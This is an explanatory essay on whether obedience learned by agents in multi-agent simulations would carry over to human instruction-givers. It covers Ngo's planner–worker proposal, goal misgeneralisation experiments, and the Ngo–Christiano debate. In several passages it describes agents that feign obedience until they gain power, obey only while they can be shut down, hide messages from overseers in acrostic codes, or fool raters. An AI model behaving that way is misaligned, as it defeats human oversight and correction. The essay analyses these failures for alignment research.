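# Why obedience learned in simulation may not carry over to humans

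## The proposal to train obedient agents in simulation

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The designers write the reward function, which is the rule that assigns rewards to events, but they don't specify the behaviour itself, which the agent learns over a very large number of attempts.

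Many attempts to train obedient agents take place in simulation, where failures do little harm. Simulated training means training in a computer-generated environment whose tasks and other participants are artificial. Those participants may be scripted bots or agents that are still learning. To be of practical use, an agent must eventually work outside the simulation, where it will meet situations that differ from those in training. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. An agent with varied training copes with minor shifts. Other shifts change something that was the same in every training run, so the agent had no chance to learn whether it mattered. In a wholly simulated environment, one such constant is that the orders never come from a human.

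In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo proposed using simulated worlds to train agents that care only about following instructions. He warned in the same text that the agents might learn to obey other artificial agents but have no inclination to obey people. His proposal concerned one possible route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with cognitive skills about as broad as a human's.

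### Behaviour that nobody rewarded

Ngo described that route in *Multi-agent safety*, a post that was online by 16 May 2020. He argues that a curriculum (the sequence of tasks or environments that an agent trains on) good enough to produce general intelligence might be very hard to write by hand, so an obvious move is to automate it. Self-play does this for games like Go, because an agent that plays against itself always has an opponent of about the right strength. Ngo extends the idea to many agents in one rich world, where each agent's progress creates new problems for the rest. He calls this "multi-agent autocurricula", a term he borrows from Joel Leibo and colleagues, and he takes the idea seriously because of human evolution.

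He then predicts that the most interesting things agents do in such worlds will be things the reward function does not directly encourage. Suppose the designers reward a group of competing agents for gathering virtual food. To gather more, the agents might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate, or form coalitions. The researchers want these skills rather than the food, but they will keep rewarding things like food gathering because it is easier to score how much food an agent has gathered than whether it has developed a theory of physics.

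This poses a problem for making the agents safe by supervising them. Much of the work on supervising very capable systems is called scalable oversight. It includes debate, in which one AI system is rewarded for exposing flaws in another's output, so that a human can judge work too hard to check unaided. Such methods assume a task that can be done well or badly. When one simulated forager misleads another about where the food is, it is unclear whether that is bad, because the task stands for nothing anyone wants done. Ngo argues that "desirable" and "undesirable" may have no clear meaning there, so an overseer could watch every minute and still not know what to penalise. He was blunter in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, a follow-up of January 2021, where he listed multi-agent training among the most dangerous ways to build AGI. He said that standard safety techniques will not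 work in it, because most of them depend on constructing a safe reward function. He cites Ecoffet and colleagues, who argue that in open-ended environments the incentives depend on the reward function in complicated ways that are hard to foresee.

Ngo thinks it is risky to let the agents develop freely in simulation and correct them later. He compares their long training in the simulated world to human evolution, and the short training for a real job that follows to the few years a person needs to learn a trade. The short stage adds skills easily, but he doubts that it reliably replaces deep motivations. For example, an agent might learn to amass resources because they were useful in nearly every situation it met. When it then trains to be a chief executive, it might drop that goal, or it might keep it and work out that the best way to achieve it is to act obedient until it has more power.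 Ngo expects the second outcome because it takes only one extra inference, whereas the first requires removing a goal that a very long training period had repeatedly reinforced. He supports this with the analogy to robust human drives and not with any experiment, so the strength of his argument depends on how well the analogy holds.

Ngo's first remedy was to have humans, or human avatars, give commands inside the simulation, with a large reward for obeying and a large penalty for disobeying. The commands should often conflict with what the agents already want, and might even conflict with what people would want in real life, so that only a motive to follow instructions fits the pattern of rewards. Ngo also asked that the commands come very clearly and directly from humans. He notes that evolution never got people to pursue inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, the spread of one's own genes,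 including the copies that relatives carry) as a goal in its own right, and he thinks this is because the concept is too abstract for human motivations to attach to. "Obey humans" should be easier to learn if the agents can see humans giving the orders.

One commenter on the post thought the chief-executive problem would recur. Agents that already value self-preservation and resources could learn that following human instructions serves both, without ever coming to value following instructions. Ngo shared the concern. He hoped it would help to introduce instructions much earlier, perhaps a fifth of the way through training instead of at the end, and he pointed out that instructions can push against the agents' existing motives in a way that ordinary work on a job cannot. Another commenter raised a problem that arises when agents share their world with rivals. If every agent obeys a voice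 from the sky, a rival can get food by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". Training would then favour agents that distrust any instruction that isn't in the exact format they are used to. These agents would obey perfectly in the simulation but might treat a person who phrased things differently as an impostor.

### The planner and the worker

Ngo published a fuller proposal on 10 September 2020. He now wanted to change the structure of the training environment rather than add rewards to it, and he took the evolution of altruism as his model. He draws on Fletcher and Doebeli's idea that altruism can spread through assortment, in which players who tend to cooperate play with one another more often than chance would predict. Humans achieve this by, for instance, recognising kin or sharing what they have heard about someone's past conduct. Changing a general feature of the ancestral environment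 should also change the outcome. Ngo suggests that if people had been able to look directly into each other's brains, cooperation would have been more beneficial and humans would now be considerably more altruistic.

Ngo says he does not think interventions like that are reliable enough to build safe AGI on. It would be easier to make each agent's reward depend on the others' rewards, but agents that share rewards may still learn to want resources or influence, since these are useful to whoever they are trying to help. Ngo wanted something narrower, which was agents that care only about fulfilling the goals of others and have no goals of their own.

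The scheme divides the labour between two roles, a planner and a worker.

The planner receives detailed instructions in ordinary language for a task, such as constructing a particular building in a simulated landscape. It knows what the building should look like, but the task is too complicated for it to do alone.

The worker never sees those instructions and receives only short commands or feedback from the planner. This is deliberate, because a worker that could read them might carry them out without listening to the planner. Instead, it has to attend to the planner to learn what will earn reward. Both agents earn the same reward, so neither gains by misleading the other.

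The pair then trains on a very wide range of tasks. Ngo describes this as meta-learning, which means training an agent on so many tasks that it gets good at learning new ones rather than mastering any one. A worker trained only on building houses could learn just to build houses, but if it is trained on a thousand unrelated jobs, the one skill useful in all of them is working out what the planner wants and doing it.

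The instructions and the planner's reward function both change within a single episode (one run of a task from start to finish). If they stayed fixed, a worker could infer the goal from the first minute of instructions and ignore the rest. Because the goal may change at any moment, a worker that does this earns less reward, so workers have an incentive to keep responding to commands that override earlier ones. Since "stop" is one such command, this is perhaps the design's most valuable feature for safety.

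Each worker also trains with many different planners. A worker trained with only one might adapt to that planner's habits of timing and phrasing, and learn to obey only that planner. Ngo calls this overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of the training examples instead of what they have in common.

The training is meant to produce obedience in a fairly strict sense. The agent should act on the current commands of the instruction-giver, human or artificial, including commands to stop or change course, and have no competing goals. When a reader of the earlier post asked whether "doing what a human wants" might be a better target, Ngo explained that he meant obeying the spirit of a command and not just its wording. He granted that the two targets are close, but preferred "obedience" because it suggests less initiative. An agent trying to do what someone wants might start acting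 before anyone has given it a command.

There is a change here in who has to do the hard work. Under ordinary supervision an overseer must notice each unwanted tendency and penalise it. Under Ngo's scheme that burden falls on whatever process generates the training environments. In symbols of this kind, for every misaligned goal $g$ that a worker might learn, training must include some environment $e$ in which

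$$R_e(\text{pursue } g) < R_e(\text{follow the planner's instructions}),$$

where $R_e$ is the reward that a way of behaving earns in $e$. If a worker has come to like hoarding timber, there must be a task in which hoarding timber loses to doing as the planner asks. The condition covers every goal the worker might learn, including goals that no designer has thought of, so it asks a great deal. If it held, Ngo hoped, the planner and worker together might be a powerful agent while each of them would be safe to use separately.

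The planner reads its instructions in English, but nothing in the reward it shares with the worker makes it give commands in English, and two agents that learn together may well settle on a private code. A reader pointed out this gap in the design to Ngo and suggested passing every message through GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, and penalising the planner for any that did not look like English. The reader also saw that this would not be enough, because the planner could send sensible English sentences and hide the real message in the first letter of each word. A worker that learned such a code would be obedient by any measure taken inside the simulation, but a human giving it orders would not know the code.

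### Three further pressures towards obedience

Ngo added three more speculative ideas, drawn from the pressures that may have made humans comparatively docile.

Specialisation can favour obedience if the planner sees much more of the world than the worker, because the worker then does best by complying. If the worker is cleverer than the planner and also sees more, it will sometimes get more reward by overruling the planner, and training will teach it to do so. Obedience is also favoured where most knowledge passes from one agent to another and is hard to derive alone, since agents that listen do better than agents that decide everything for themselves. Designers could strengthen this effect by giving the agents a permanent record that all of them can read and write. Tasks that need large-scale coordination should also favour obedience, because an agent acting alone achieves nothing in them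 and other agents may learn to detect and punish those that don't cooperate.

Specialisation produces obedience by ensuring that the worker knows less than the instruction-giver. But a highly capable worker taking orders from a person may well know more than that person, and by Ngo's own reasoning, overriding the instruction-giver can then be advantageous.

Ngo presented these ideas without experiments. In *Shaping safer goals*, his introduction to the series containing both posts, he calls the techniques "speculative brainstorming" and says he is not confident in any of them. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research in the field, led with the series. Nicholas, who summarised it, said that evidence from existing machine-learning systems would make the ideas much more convincing. Rohin Shah thought the picture of AGI arising from interaction among agents was important and plausible.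 He did not particularly expect any of the proposals to be substantially useful, but he was not confident that they would be useless either.

### What Ngo thought might go wrong

Ngo stated the weakness of his proposal in a few sentences which run several claims together. They are easier to assess apart:

1. The concepts that agents learn in simulation may not carry over to the real world.
2. In particular, agents may learn the goal of obeying a broad class of artificial agents and yet not want to obey humans, because humans are very different from those agents.
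3. It is especially hard to predict how an artificial agent's goals will carry over, because human reasoning about goals often falls into anthropomorphic optimism, Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for expecting a non-human process to produce the outcome a human would prefer.
4. Two things may help: adversarial training, which means deliberately searching for situations in which the agent goes wrong and training on them, in many domains and with humans directly involved in some; and thorough testing.

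Obedience could fail to carry over to humans even if the agent's concepts did, although Ngo offers the claim about obedience as an example of the claim about concepts. An agent might leave the simulation with no workable idea of what a human is. But it might also understand humans very well, including every word they say, and have learned a goal that doesn't involve them. The problem would then be which of its concepts the goal refers to. The remark about prediction concerns the people making the forecasts rather than the agents. It would be a reason for caution even if the agents turned out to obey humans, because nobody would have had good reason to count on that beforehand.

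Ngo says the agents may fail to obey humans, but he doesn't attach a probability to it. His scheme uses many planners to widen the class of instruction-givers that a worker obeys, and it is an open question whether that class will become wide enough to include people. In his May post, he wanted commands to come clearly and directly from humans. In his September post, the instruction-givers were mostly artificial agents, because he expected human oversight to be too expensive for more than a small minority of training time. This reliance on artificial instruction-givers raises the doubt about whether the workers would obey humans.

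### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Two years later, the failure that Ngo described had a name and a definition. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) begins with how any learning method can go wrong. A neural network computes a different function for each setting $\theta$ of its adjustable numbers, and training chooses a setting by scoring how well its function does on the training data. Two settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, may both score well there and still behave differently on new data. Which one training produces depends partly on luck, such as the random numbers the network starts from, and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Distribution shift makes failure more likely because it introduces situations where the two settings behave differently.

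Often the result is just an agent that stops working. Goal misgeneralisation is a more specific failure, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend, although the feedback it got in training was correct. Shah and colleagues looked for examples with three properties:

- The agent behaves well in training and badly in the new setting, with no further training in between.
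- It visibly keeps clear capabilities in the new setting.
- Its behaviour there fits some goal, in the sense that there is a non-trivial task on which it scores close to the best possible.

Shah and colleagues use "goal" to mean a description that fits an agent's behaviour. Behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view the agent as performing the corresponding task well. A learned goal is the one that best describes what a trained agent competently pursues, whether or not anything inside the agent represents it. Saying that a worker "wants" to obey its planner is shorthand for this kind of description.

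Their clearest example comes from a simulated world similar to the ones Ngo had in mind. The agent moves around a three-dimensional landscape with obstacles and has to visit several coloured spheres in the right order. The order is random in each episode, and the agent does not know it at the start. It earns positive reward for the correct next sphere and negative reward for a wrong one, and it can see the rewards it has received so far. For part of the time, an expert bot visits the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to earn reward by following the bot and remembering the route after the bot had disappeared.

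Then the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. An agent whose goal was to visit the spheres correctly would follow for a while, notice the penalties and start exploring for itself. The trained agent kept following. It steered skilfully around the obstacles, collected one penalty after another, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. No one had ever rewarded it for following a partner, only for visiting the right spheres, but in training the two had always gone together. (The training did include a side task of predicting where the partner was, which may have made following easier to learn.)

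In another test, the same agent simply broke down when the researchers flipped its visual input upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This was also a failure to generalise, but the behaviour can't be attributed to any goal. It also does little damage, since an agent that does nothing or acts at random usually scores about 0 or 1 in this world. The agent that followed the anti-expert scored far below zero because its skills were intact.

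Shah and colleagues also distinguish goal misgeneralisation from specification gaming, in which the designers write a faulty reward function and the agent exploits the fault. In the spheres example, the feedback was always correct but left open which of two goals the agent should learn, so checking the reward function for mistakes would have found none. Their evidence leaves it uncertain how common the problem is because, as they acknowledge, they designed many of their examples to display it. The sphere-following agent is stronger evidence, since they found its behaviour in a system built for other research.

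Ngo's worker fits this definition only if it is capable of the intended goal in the new setting. Shah and colleagues provisionally take this to mean that a little extra tuning would be enough to make it do the task well. A worker that cannot understand the first human it meets, perhaps because it learned a private code with its planners, has a capability problem, like the upside-down agent. Ngo was worried about a worker that could easily follow the human's commands but competently does something else, such as continuing to obey whatever artificial agent is nearby. More practice with human language would help the first worker but would not change the second one's goal.

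## Why training leaves open whom the agent will obey

Suppose Ngo's training goes as well as it could. A worker trains with 1,000 artificial planners and never meets a human. By the end it carries out every command, including commands to stop, and earns the highest possible reward in every episode. Its designers then connect it to the machinery on a real building site, where the manager is a person.

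The perfect record does not settle whether the worker will obey her. A training algorithm changes an agent only in response to reward, and the reward depends on what the agent did in the situations it actually met. Let $D$ be the set of those situations, and let $\pi_g(s)$ be what a worker with goal $g$ does in situation $s$. If two goals $g$ and $h$ satisfy

$$\pi_g(s) = \pi_h(s) \quad \text{for every } s \in D,$$

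they earn exactly the same reward, and the feedback gives the algorithm no reason to prefer either. One of them may be the intended goal, which is what the designers want the agent to pursue. The other is then a proxy goal, a different goal that earns the same reward in training. Only a distinguishing situation, in which the two goals call for different actions, could separate them, and $D$ contains none. The outcome then depends on chance and on the inductive bias of the learning method.

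Ngo wanted every misaligned goal to earn less reward than following the planner's instructions in at least one training environment. Training can't meet this condition for the goal "obey artificial agents" if every planner is artificial and nobody else gives orders. A worker with that goal follows the planner's instructions in every environment, so it never earns less than an obedient worker. Generating more environments of the same kind doesn't change that.

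### Six rules that earn the same reward

In this simulation, only planners give the worker commands. Every planner is artificial, belongs to the simulated world, shares the worker's reward, and sends its commands as text messages that open with a task number. Disobeying a planner always reduces the worker's reward. The worker could base its obedience on any one of these facts, including the planner role itself, and still obey every command in training.

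On the building site, the rules that the worker might have learned lead to different behavior. The table below lists six of these rules and what each leads the worker to do in three situations. In the first, the manager gives an order in her own words. In the second, her order conflicts with one from an AI program that schedules deliveries. In the third, a human stranger with no authority sends an order in the planners' format.

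| Rule the worker learned | The manager gives an order | The manager and the AI program disagree | A stranger copies the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey whoever holds the planner role | Obeys, if it recognises that she runs the job | Obeys whichever of them runs the job | Ignores the order, unless the format convinces it that the stranger runs the job |
| Obey artificial agents | Ignores her | Obeys the program | Ignores the order, unless it takes the stranger for an AI |
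| Obey messages in the trained format | Ignores her until she uses the format | Obeys whichever uses the format, probably the program | Obeys |
| Obey whoever shares the worker's reward | Obeys, if it believes she gains when it gains | Obeys the one whose interests look closer to its own | Ignores the order, unless it takes the format as a sign of shared interests |
| Obey whoever can penalise the worker | Obeys for as long as she can have it retrained or shut down | Obeys the one that can penalise it more | Ignores the order, unless the stranger can penalise it |
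| Obey while in this kind of world | Has no reason to obey | Has no reason to obey either | Has no reason to obey |

Only the rule about the planner role comes close to what the designers wanted, and even that rule requires the worker to recognise the role when a human holds it. "Obey artificial agents" is the outcome Ngo named. A worker that obeys whoever can penalise it might be the hardest to catch. It would follow the manager's orders for as long as she could have it retrained, and nobody watching the site would notice anything wrong.

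The worker could also have learned a combination, such as "obey artificial agents that use the format". Six conditions give $2^6 - 1 = 63$ rules that require one or more of them. All 63 earn full reward, so we cannot tell from the training record which one the worker learned. The manager, speaking in her own words on a real site, meets at most three of the conditions: she holds the role, she can penalise the worker, and perhaps she shares its interests. The worker would therefore obey her under at most $2^3 - 1 = 7$ of the 63 rules. The chance of obedience is not simply one in nine, because a learning method does not pick rules at random.

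Two of the rules come from a comment on *Multi-agent safety*. The commenter uses the example of a rival shouting "bring food" from a tree to describe how agents come to trust a precise signal. The commenter also suggests that training might select agents that want to live and know that disobedience will get them killed. Such agents would obey perfectly until they left the simulation, when disobedience would no longer threaten their lives.

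Ngo's large penalties and unwelcome commands don't obviously address obedience from fear. An agent that obeys from fear will carry out commands it dislikes as long as the penalty for refusing is worse, and larger penalties only strengthen its reason to comply. The exception is a command that would destroy the agent. Another commenter on the post considered giving such a command to agents that start out with a drive to survive, and suggested that designers might want the survival instinct to prevail unless a more specific order overrides it. A fatal command would distinguish an agent that obeys only to survive, and so has no reason to comply, from an agent that complies because it has no competing goals.

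### What a thousand planners rule out

Training with many planners eliminates some rules about whom to obey. If the 1,000 planners appear equally often, a worker that obeys only planner 17 earns its full reward in about one episode in a thousand, and training will quickly push it towards a broader rule. The same happens to a worker that responds only to commands that arrive every ten seconds, or only to planners that prefer short words. The worker cannot rely on any trait that varies among the planners, because it would then fail with some of them.

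The agent's rule for whom to obey can depend on anything the planners in training have in common. All 1,000 planners are artificial, so the agent could learn to obey only artificial planners, and training with a million of them would not rule this out. How the planners differ matters much more than how many there are, and designers who want to remove a particular rule have to vary the fact it depends on.

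A reasonable reply on Ngo's behalf is that the worker can respond only to what it observes, such as the wording of a message or the delay before a reply, and not to the bare fact that a planner is artificial. If the planners vary so much that a typed message from a person falls well within their range, the worker may treat the person as one more planner. I think this is the best argument for using many planners, but it depends on the human giving the worker no new cue, and a manager may give several by speaking aloud, changing her mind mid-sentence and going home in the evening.

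Some of the other rules are easier to remove. Varying the message format deals with the rule about format. Removing the rule about shared reward would require planners whose rewards differ from the worker's, which means giving up a feature of Ngo's scheme. Such planners might send the worker on useless errands, and the worker might learn to distrust them.

The rule about penalties is harder to separate from obedience, because designers need a situation in which disobeying brings no penalty. An obedient worker and a disobedient one then get the same reward, so the reward can't teach the worker to obey. Designers could instead let the worker believe that nobody will penalise it, and then penalise it anyway if it disobeys. This would teach it something, though perhaps only to be slower to believe it is safe. No episode inside the simulation can count against the rule "obey while in this kind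 of world", and a worker that had learned this rule would also pass any test it believed was part of the simulation.

### When "agent" has no clear meaning outside the simulation

Ngo accepts that his approach relies heavily on agents generalising the concept of obedience to real tasks. He thinks any competitive safety proposal will probably have to rely on some sort of generalisation. In *Multi-agent safety* he hopes that obedience will generalise unusually well, because it builds on other concepts that agents may acquire naturally when they train together.

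One of those concepts is presumably "agent", and the six rules presuppose that the worker can apply it on the building site, which it may not be able to do. In the simulation, an agent might be anything that has an identity number and makes one move per time step. Nothing on the site fits that description. The manager has no identity number, and some of her orders arrive through an assistant or through a program that forwards what she wrote the day before. If the worker's goal is to obey the agent in charge, it isn't clear whether that agent is the manager, the assistant or the program.

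A goal can lose its meaning in this way even when an agent stays where it is and only improves its understanding of the world. De Blanc (2011) set out to solve this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's ontology is its model of the world, including the things and states in that model. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. Its new model is better, but the agent can't use it to work out how well it is meeting its goal.

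De Blanc's solution is to translate. Let $O_0$ be the old ontology and $O_1$ the new one, and let the goal be a utility function $U$ that gives a number to each state in $O_0$. The agent needs a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones, and it can then value a new state by looking up its old counterpart:

$$U_{\text{new}} = U \circ \phi, \qquad \phi : O_1 \to O_0.$$

The map may be uncertain and assign one new state to several old ones with different probabilities. To find a good map, de Blanc asks that each model be able to stand in for the other. Suppose the agent translates its current state into the old model, predicts there what an action will do, and translates the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. In symbols,

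$$\phi^{-1}\, T_0^x\, \phi \approx T_1^x \quad \text{for every action } x,$$

where $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ hold the probabilities with which action $x$ leads from one state to another in the two models, and $\phi^{-1}$ is a second map from old states to new ones, which need not be an exact inverse. The two models should also agree, after translation, about what the agent will see.

De Blanc tried this on a very small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. A program searched for the best maps between the old corridor and the new one by making small improvements from random starting points, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. In that run, each end of the new corridor corresponded to the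 same end of the old one, and the new middle place was split almost evenly between the two old inner places. The translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

The worker's case is harder than the one de Blanc considers. He expects a good map between the two ontologies to exist because both model the same reality and should therefore resemble each other. The worker's old model may have been an accurate model of the simulation rather than of the building site. De Blanc also assumes that the agent's senses and possible movements stay the same, and he leaves open what to do when someone replaces its sensors or motors, as the designers do when they connect the worker to real machines. He calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also requires a goal that someone has written down, and a trained network may contain no such goal to translate.

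De Blanc mentions that designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's raw inputs, since the set of possible inputs doesn't change when the model does. He finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, not the agent's inputs. The rule "obey messages in the trained format" is close to such a goal. It would carry over to the building site more cleanly than the other rules, but it is also the one that would make the worker obey a stranger who copies the format.

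Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, describes a broader version of the problem that he calls model splintering, in which an idea that works well in one imperfect model no longer has a definite meaning in another. *Reward splintering for AI design* gives the example of happiness, which it treats as a set of features that usually occur together. Happy people tend to smile, to feel that life is good, and to be safe or successful. Nobody needs to decide which of these features *is* happiness until they stop occurring together.

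For the worker, "instruction-giver" was such a bundle, made up of six conditions that always occurred together in the simulation. On the building site, the manager meets some of these conditions, the scheduling program meets others, and a forged message may meet only the one about format.

The worker can also disobey without its concepts splintering. One of Armstrong's readers gave the example of an image classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs and has learned to sort them by colour. It will call a white cat a dog, even though its concepts haven't changed. Similarly, a worker may have a precise concept of an artificial agent, apply it correctly on the building site, and conclude that the manager isn't one. Better concepts would not make it obey her, because its goal never included doing so.

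Armstrong hopes that an AI could notice when its concepts are splintering and then act cautiously or ask people for feedback. This seems sensible for a concept like happiness. It helps less when the AI is unsure whom to obey, because a worker that doesn't know whether to obey the manager or the scheduling program must first decide which of them to ask.

### Following the order and serving the person

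Even a worker that recognises the manager and accepts her authority could have learned either to carry out orders or to give the person giving them what she wants. Ngo regarded the two goals as close, but they can conflict, and *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) works out when they do.

In their model a human repeatedly orders a robot to take some action, and the robot chooses whether to comply. Both want the same outcome, but only the human knows the preferences, written $\theta$, that determine how good each action is. The human makes mistakes and chooses better actions more often than worse ones, without always choosing the best. One robot simply carries out each order. Another treats the orders as evidence about $\theta$ and does whatever looks best given its current estimate. Milli and colleagues measure what the human gains from the robot's independence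 at step $n$ as

$$\Delta_n = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_n, a_n) - R(s_n, o_n)\big],$$

where $s_n$ is the situation, $o_n$ the order, $a_n$ the robot's actual choice and $R$ the value to the human. A robot that always obeys has $\Delta_n = 0$, so any gain requires some disobedience.

"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot never does worse on average than one that obeys blindly, provided its model of the human is right. The paper also proves that this robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. As it learns more about a fallible human, it becomes less obedient, until it follows her orders only when they are the best ones available.

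When a worker shares its planner's reward, training doesn't favour plain obedience. If the planner always gives the best possible order, the worker gets the same reward whether it has learned to follow orders or to serve the planner's aims, so training can't distinguish the two. If the planner sometimes makes mistakes, a worker that understands the planner's aims can get more reward by correcting those mistakes. Ngo's idea of letting the worker see little of its surroundings would reduce the problem.

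A worker that had learned to serve its planners' aims might do badly with a human, even if it wanted to serve her too. Milli and colleagues tested what happens when a robot's model leaves out some of the features that matter to the person. The robot became less obedient than it should have been, and the person could end up worse off than with a robot that obeyed blindly. The effect was milder when the model included extra, irrelevant features. The robot then became more obedient and still did better than one that obeyed blindly. A worker whose planners cared only about finished buildings may not know that people also care about noise, or about an old tree on the site. When the manager orders it to stop work at night, it may treat the order as a mistake.

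Milli and colleagues offer a partial remedy. A robot that uses one common method of estimating preferences should follow almost any first order it receives, because there is nearly always some set of preferences that would make the order sensible. If it would often reject first orders, its model of the person is probably missing something. They had a robot obey its first ten orders while running this check on each one. Depending on the results, it then either acted on its own estimates or kept obeying. It did better than an unchecked robot when its model lacked relevant features, and equally well when no features were missing. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience in the meantime. The analysis assumes that the robot already knows whose preferences it should serve.

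### Obedience or high scores

An agent might instead learn to care about the score itself, and obey only because obedience usually raises it. This goal also earns full reward in training, and it doesn't depend on who gives the orders. The commenter who raised the problem of fear also imagined telling a crowd of simulated agents to jump, and automatically selecting those that stay off the ground longest. The agents learn to leap off cliffs or climb trees, which satisfies the scoring program but isn't quite what they were told to do.

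Ngo discussed this possibility with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, in the comments on his post *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reports of crime when people wanted less crime. Ngo questioned that scenario. He thought designers could provide enough examples, mostly simulated ones together with training on text, to pin down the concept "follow instructions" reasonably well, but not enough to pin down something as specific as reducing reports of crime. He therefore expected that an agent that took on long projects in the real world would do so because it had learned to follow instructions in general.

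Christiano replied that a very natural version of "follow instructions" is to do whatever the instruction-giver would rate highly. Training rewards high ratings, so an agent that followed instructions without regard to the ratings would probably do noticeably worse in training. He also thought that "what she would rate highly if asked" was, if anything, a more definite target than "the spirit of her instructions". He did not find it far-fetched that a preference for reward could survive the move out of simulation. If an agent has learned to work out what earns reward and then get it in a wide variety of simulated worlds, it might keep looking for something like reward in the real one.

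Ngo based his answer on what the agent can observe. During training it receives instructions, talks to a person to clarify them, and acts on what it hears. The reward changes the agent from outside, and the agent may never form a concept of it, just as humans evolved without a concept of genetic fitness. But it will certainly need a concept of what people intend. Ngo therefore expected its goals to form around human intentions. Designers can show an agent its rewards, but he thought it safer and more useful not to.

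Ngo acknowledged a weakness in this argument: whenever the person giving the rating can be fooled, an agent that aims for high ratings will get higher ones than an agent that aims to do as it is told. He responded that agents will be bad at fooling people for most of their training, so their basic motives will have formed before deception improves their ratings. He also doubted that a modest amount of later training would change those motives much, though he recalled from an earlier discussion that Christiano thought it might. Christiano added that existing models were already close to responding to quirks in how people labelled or evaluated their work, and could more or less build simple models of the oversight process. If so, agents may acquire a concept of the score earlier than Ngo expected.

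The sphere-following agent that Shah and colleagues studied offers some evidence on this question, although it wasn't built to settle it. The agent could see its rewards, yet it kept following its partner as the penalties accumulated. An agent that cared mainly about its score would have stopped. This fits Ngo's view that goals form around whatever the agent responds to during training. But this is only one agent, and it had learned to follow whoever was in front of it, so its behavior gives little reason to expect obedience to humans.

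Ngo also argued from the difference between the feedback that trains an agent and the evidence people later use to judge it. An agent needs so much training feedback that each piece must take little effort to produce. Once the agent is in use, people can examine its effects for years, and he imagined whole academic disciplines doing so. He thought very few motives would lead an agent to do well under both kinds of scrutiny and still go against what people want. Christiano expected a smaller gap between the two. He thought it quite realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of year-long plans for training, and he expected developers to adjust their methods until agents did well on the later evaluations too. He also thought that an agent that wanted high ratings would look good over long periods, so people could not tell from its results which training methods produced the goal they intended.

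By the end, Ngo and Christiano did not disagree very much. Ngo found it more plausible that an agent would learn to seek high ratings in general than that it would learn many narrow goals, such as reducing reports of crime, but he had no strong opinion about how likely this was. Christiano thought there was a 25% to 75% chance that people could get an agent to generalise in some suitably helpful way if they really tried. One of his best guides was animal breeding, where selecting for a particular temperament seems possible but difficult. He was more hopeful about a series of short steps, in which each model stays helpful just long enough to help train a slightly more capable one.

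The worker with 1,000 artificial planners got its scores from a program, never from a person. If it learned to seek high scores, it will find no program on the building site to give them. Christiano foresaw a similar problem. He wrote that an agent that can confirm that no training process is holding it to account may face "a kind of existential crisis", because it has never met such a situation and its goal no longer specifies what to aim for. It might care about the data that the training algorithm receives or about its own sensor readings, two things that were never separate before.

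Ngo complained that the argument depended heavily on the idea that some generalisations are more natural than others, which as far as he knew nobody had properly explored. Christiano pointed to some earlier writing on the subject, but agreed that the idea was critical and that he had hardly examined it in his original post.

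## What decides which goal is learned

Ngo and Christiano agreed that much depended on which generalisations come naturally to a learning system, but neither had much evidence about it. Researchers have since trained small agents on tasks where two or more goals earn the same reward, then moved them to settings where the goals conflict. The tasks are far simpler than running a building site, with a single agent looking at a picture of a maze or video-game level and moving to an object. This simplicity lets researchers train hundreds of agents and change one thing at a time.

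### Coins, cheese and keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. They adapted games from Procgen, an arcade-style set in which a program generates every level afresh, so an agent can't succeed by memorising levels. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for collecting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as competently as before. It still collected the coin more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin had some influence. Varying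 the coin's position during training makes the failure less common.

The first of two maze experiments had the same structure. The agent learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it still went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese at random spots within a region around the corner. Going to the corner no longer earned full reward, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This is a problem for Ngo's condition that every misaligned goal should earn less than obedience in at least one training environment, because a small loss of reward may not dislodge a goal that the learning method favours.

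In the third game, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, but only opening chests earned reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying.

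Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may be easier because it depends on simpler features, because it depends on features that the learning method favours, or because it comes up more often. Collecting keys is an example of the last kind, since an agent can make progress on it more often than on opening chests. "Move right" seems to be easier to learn than "reach the coin", although the experiment doesn't establish why.

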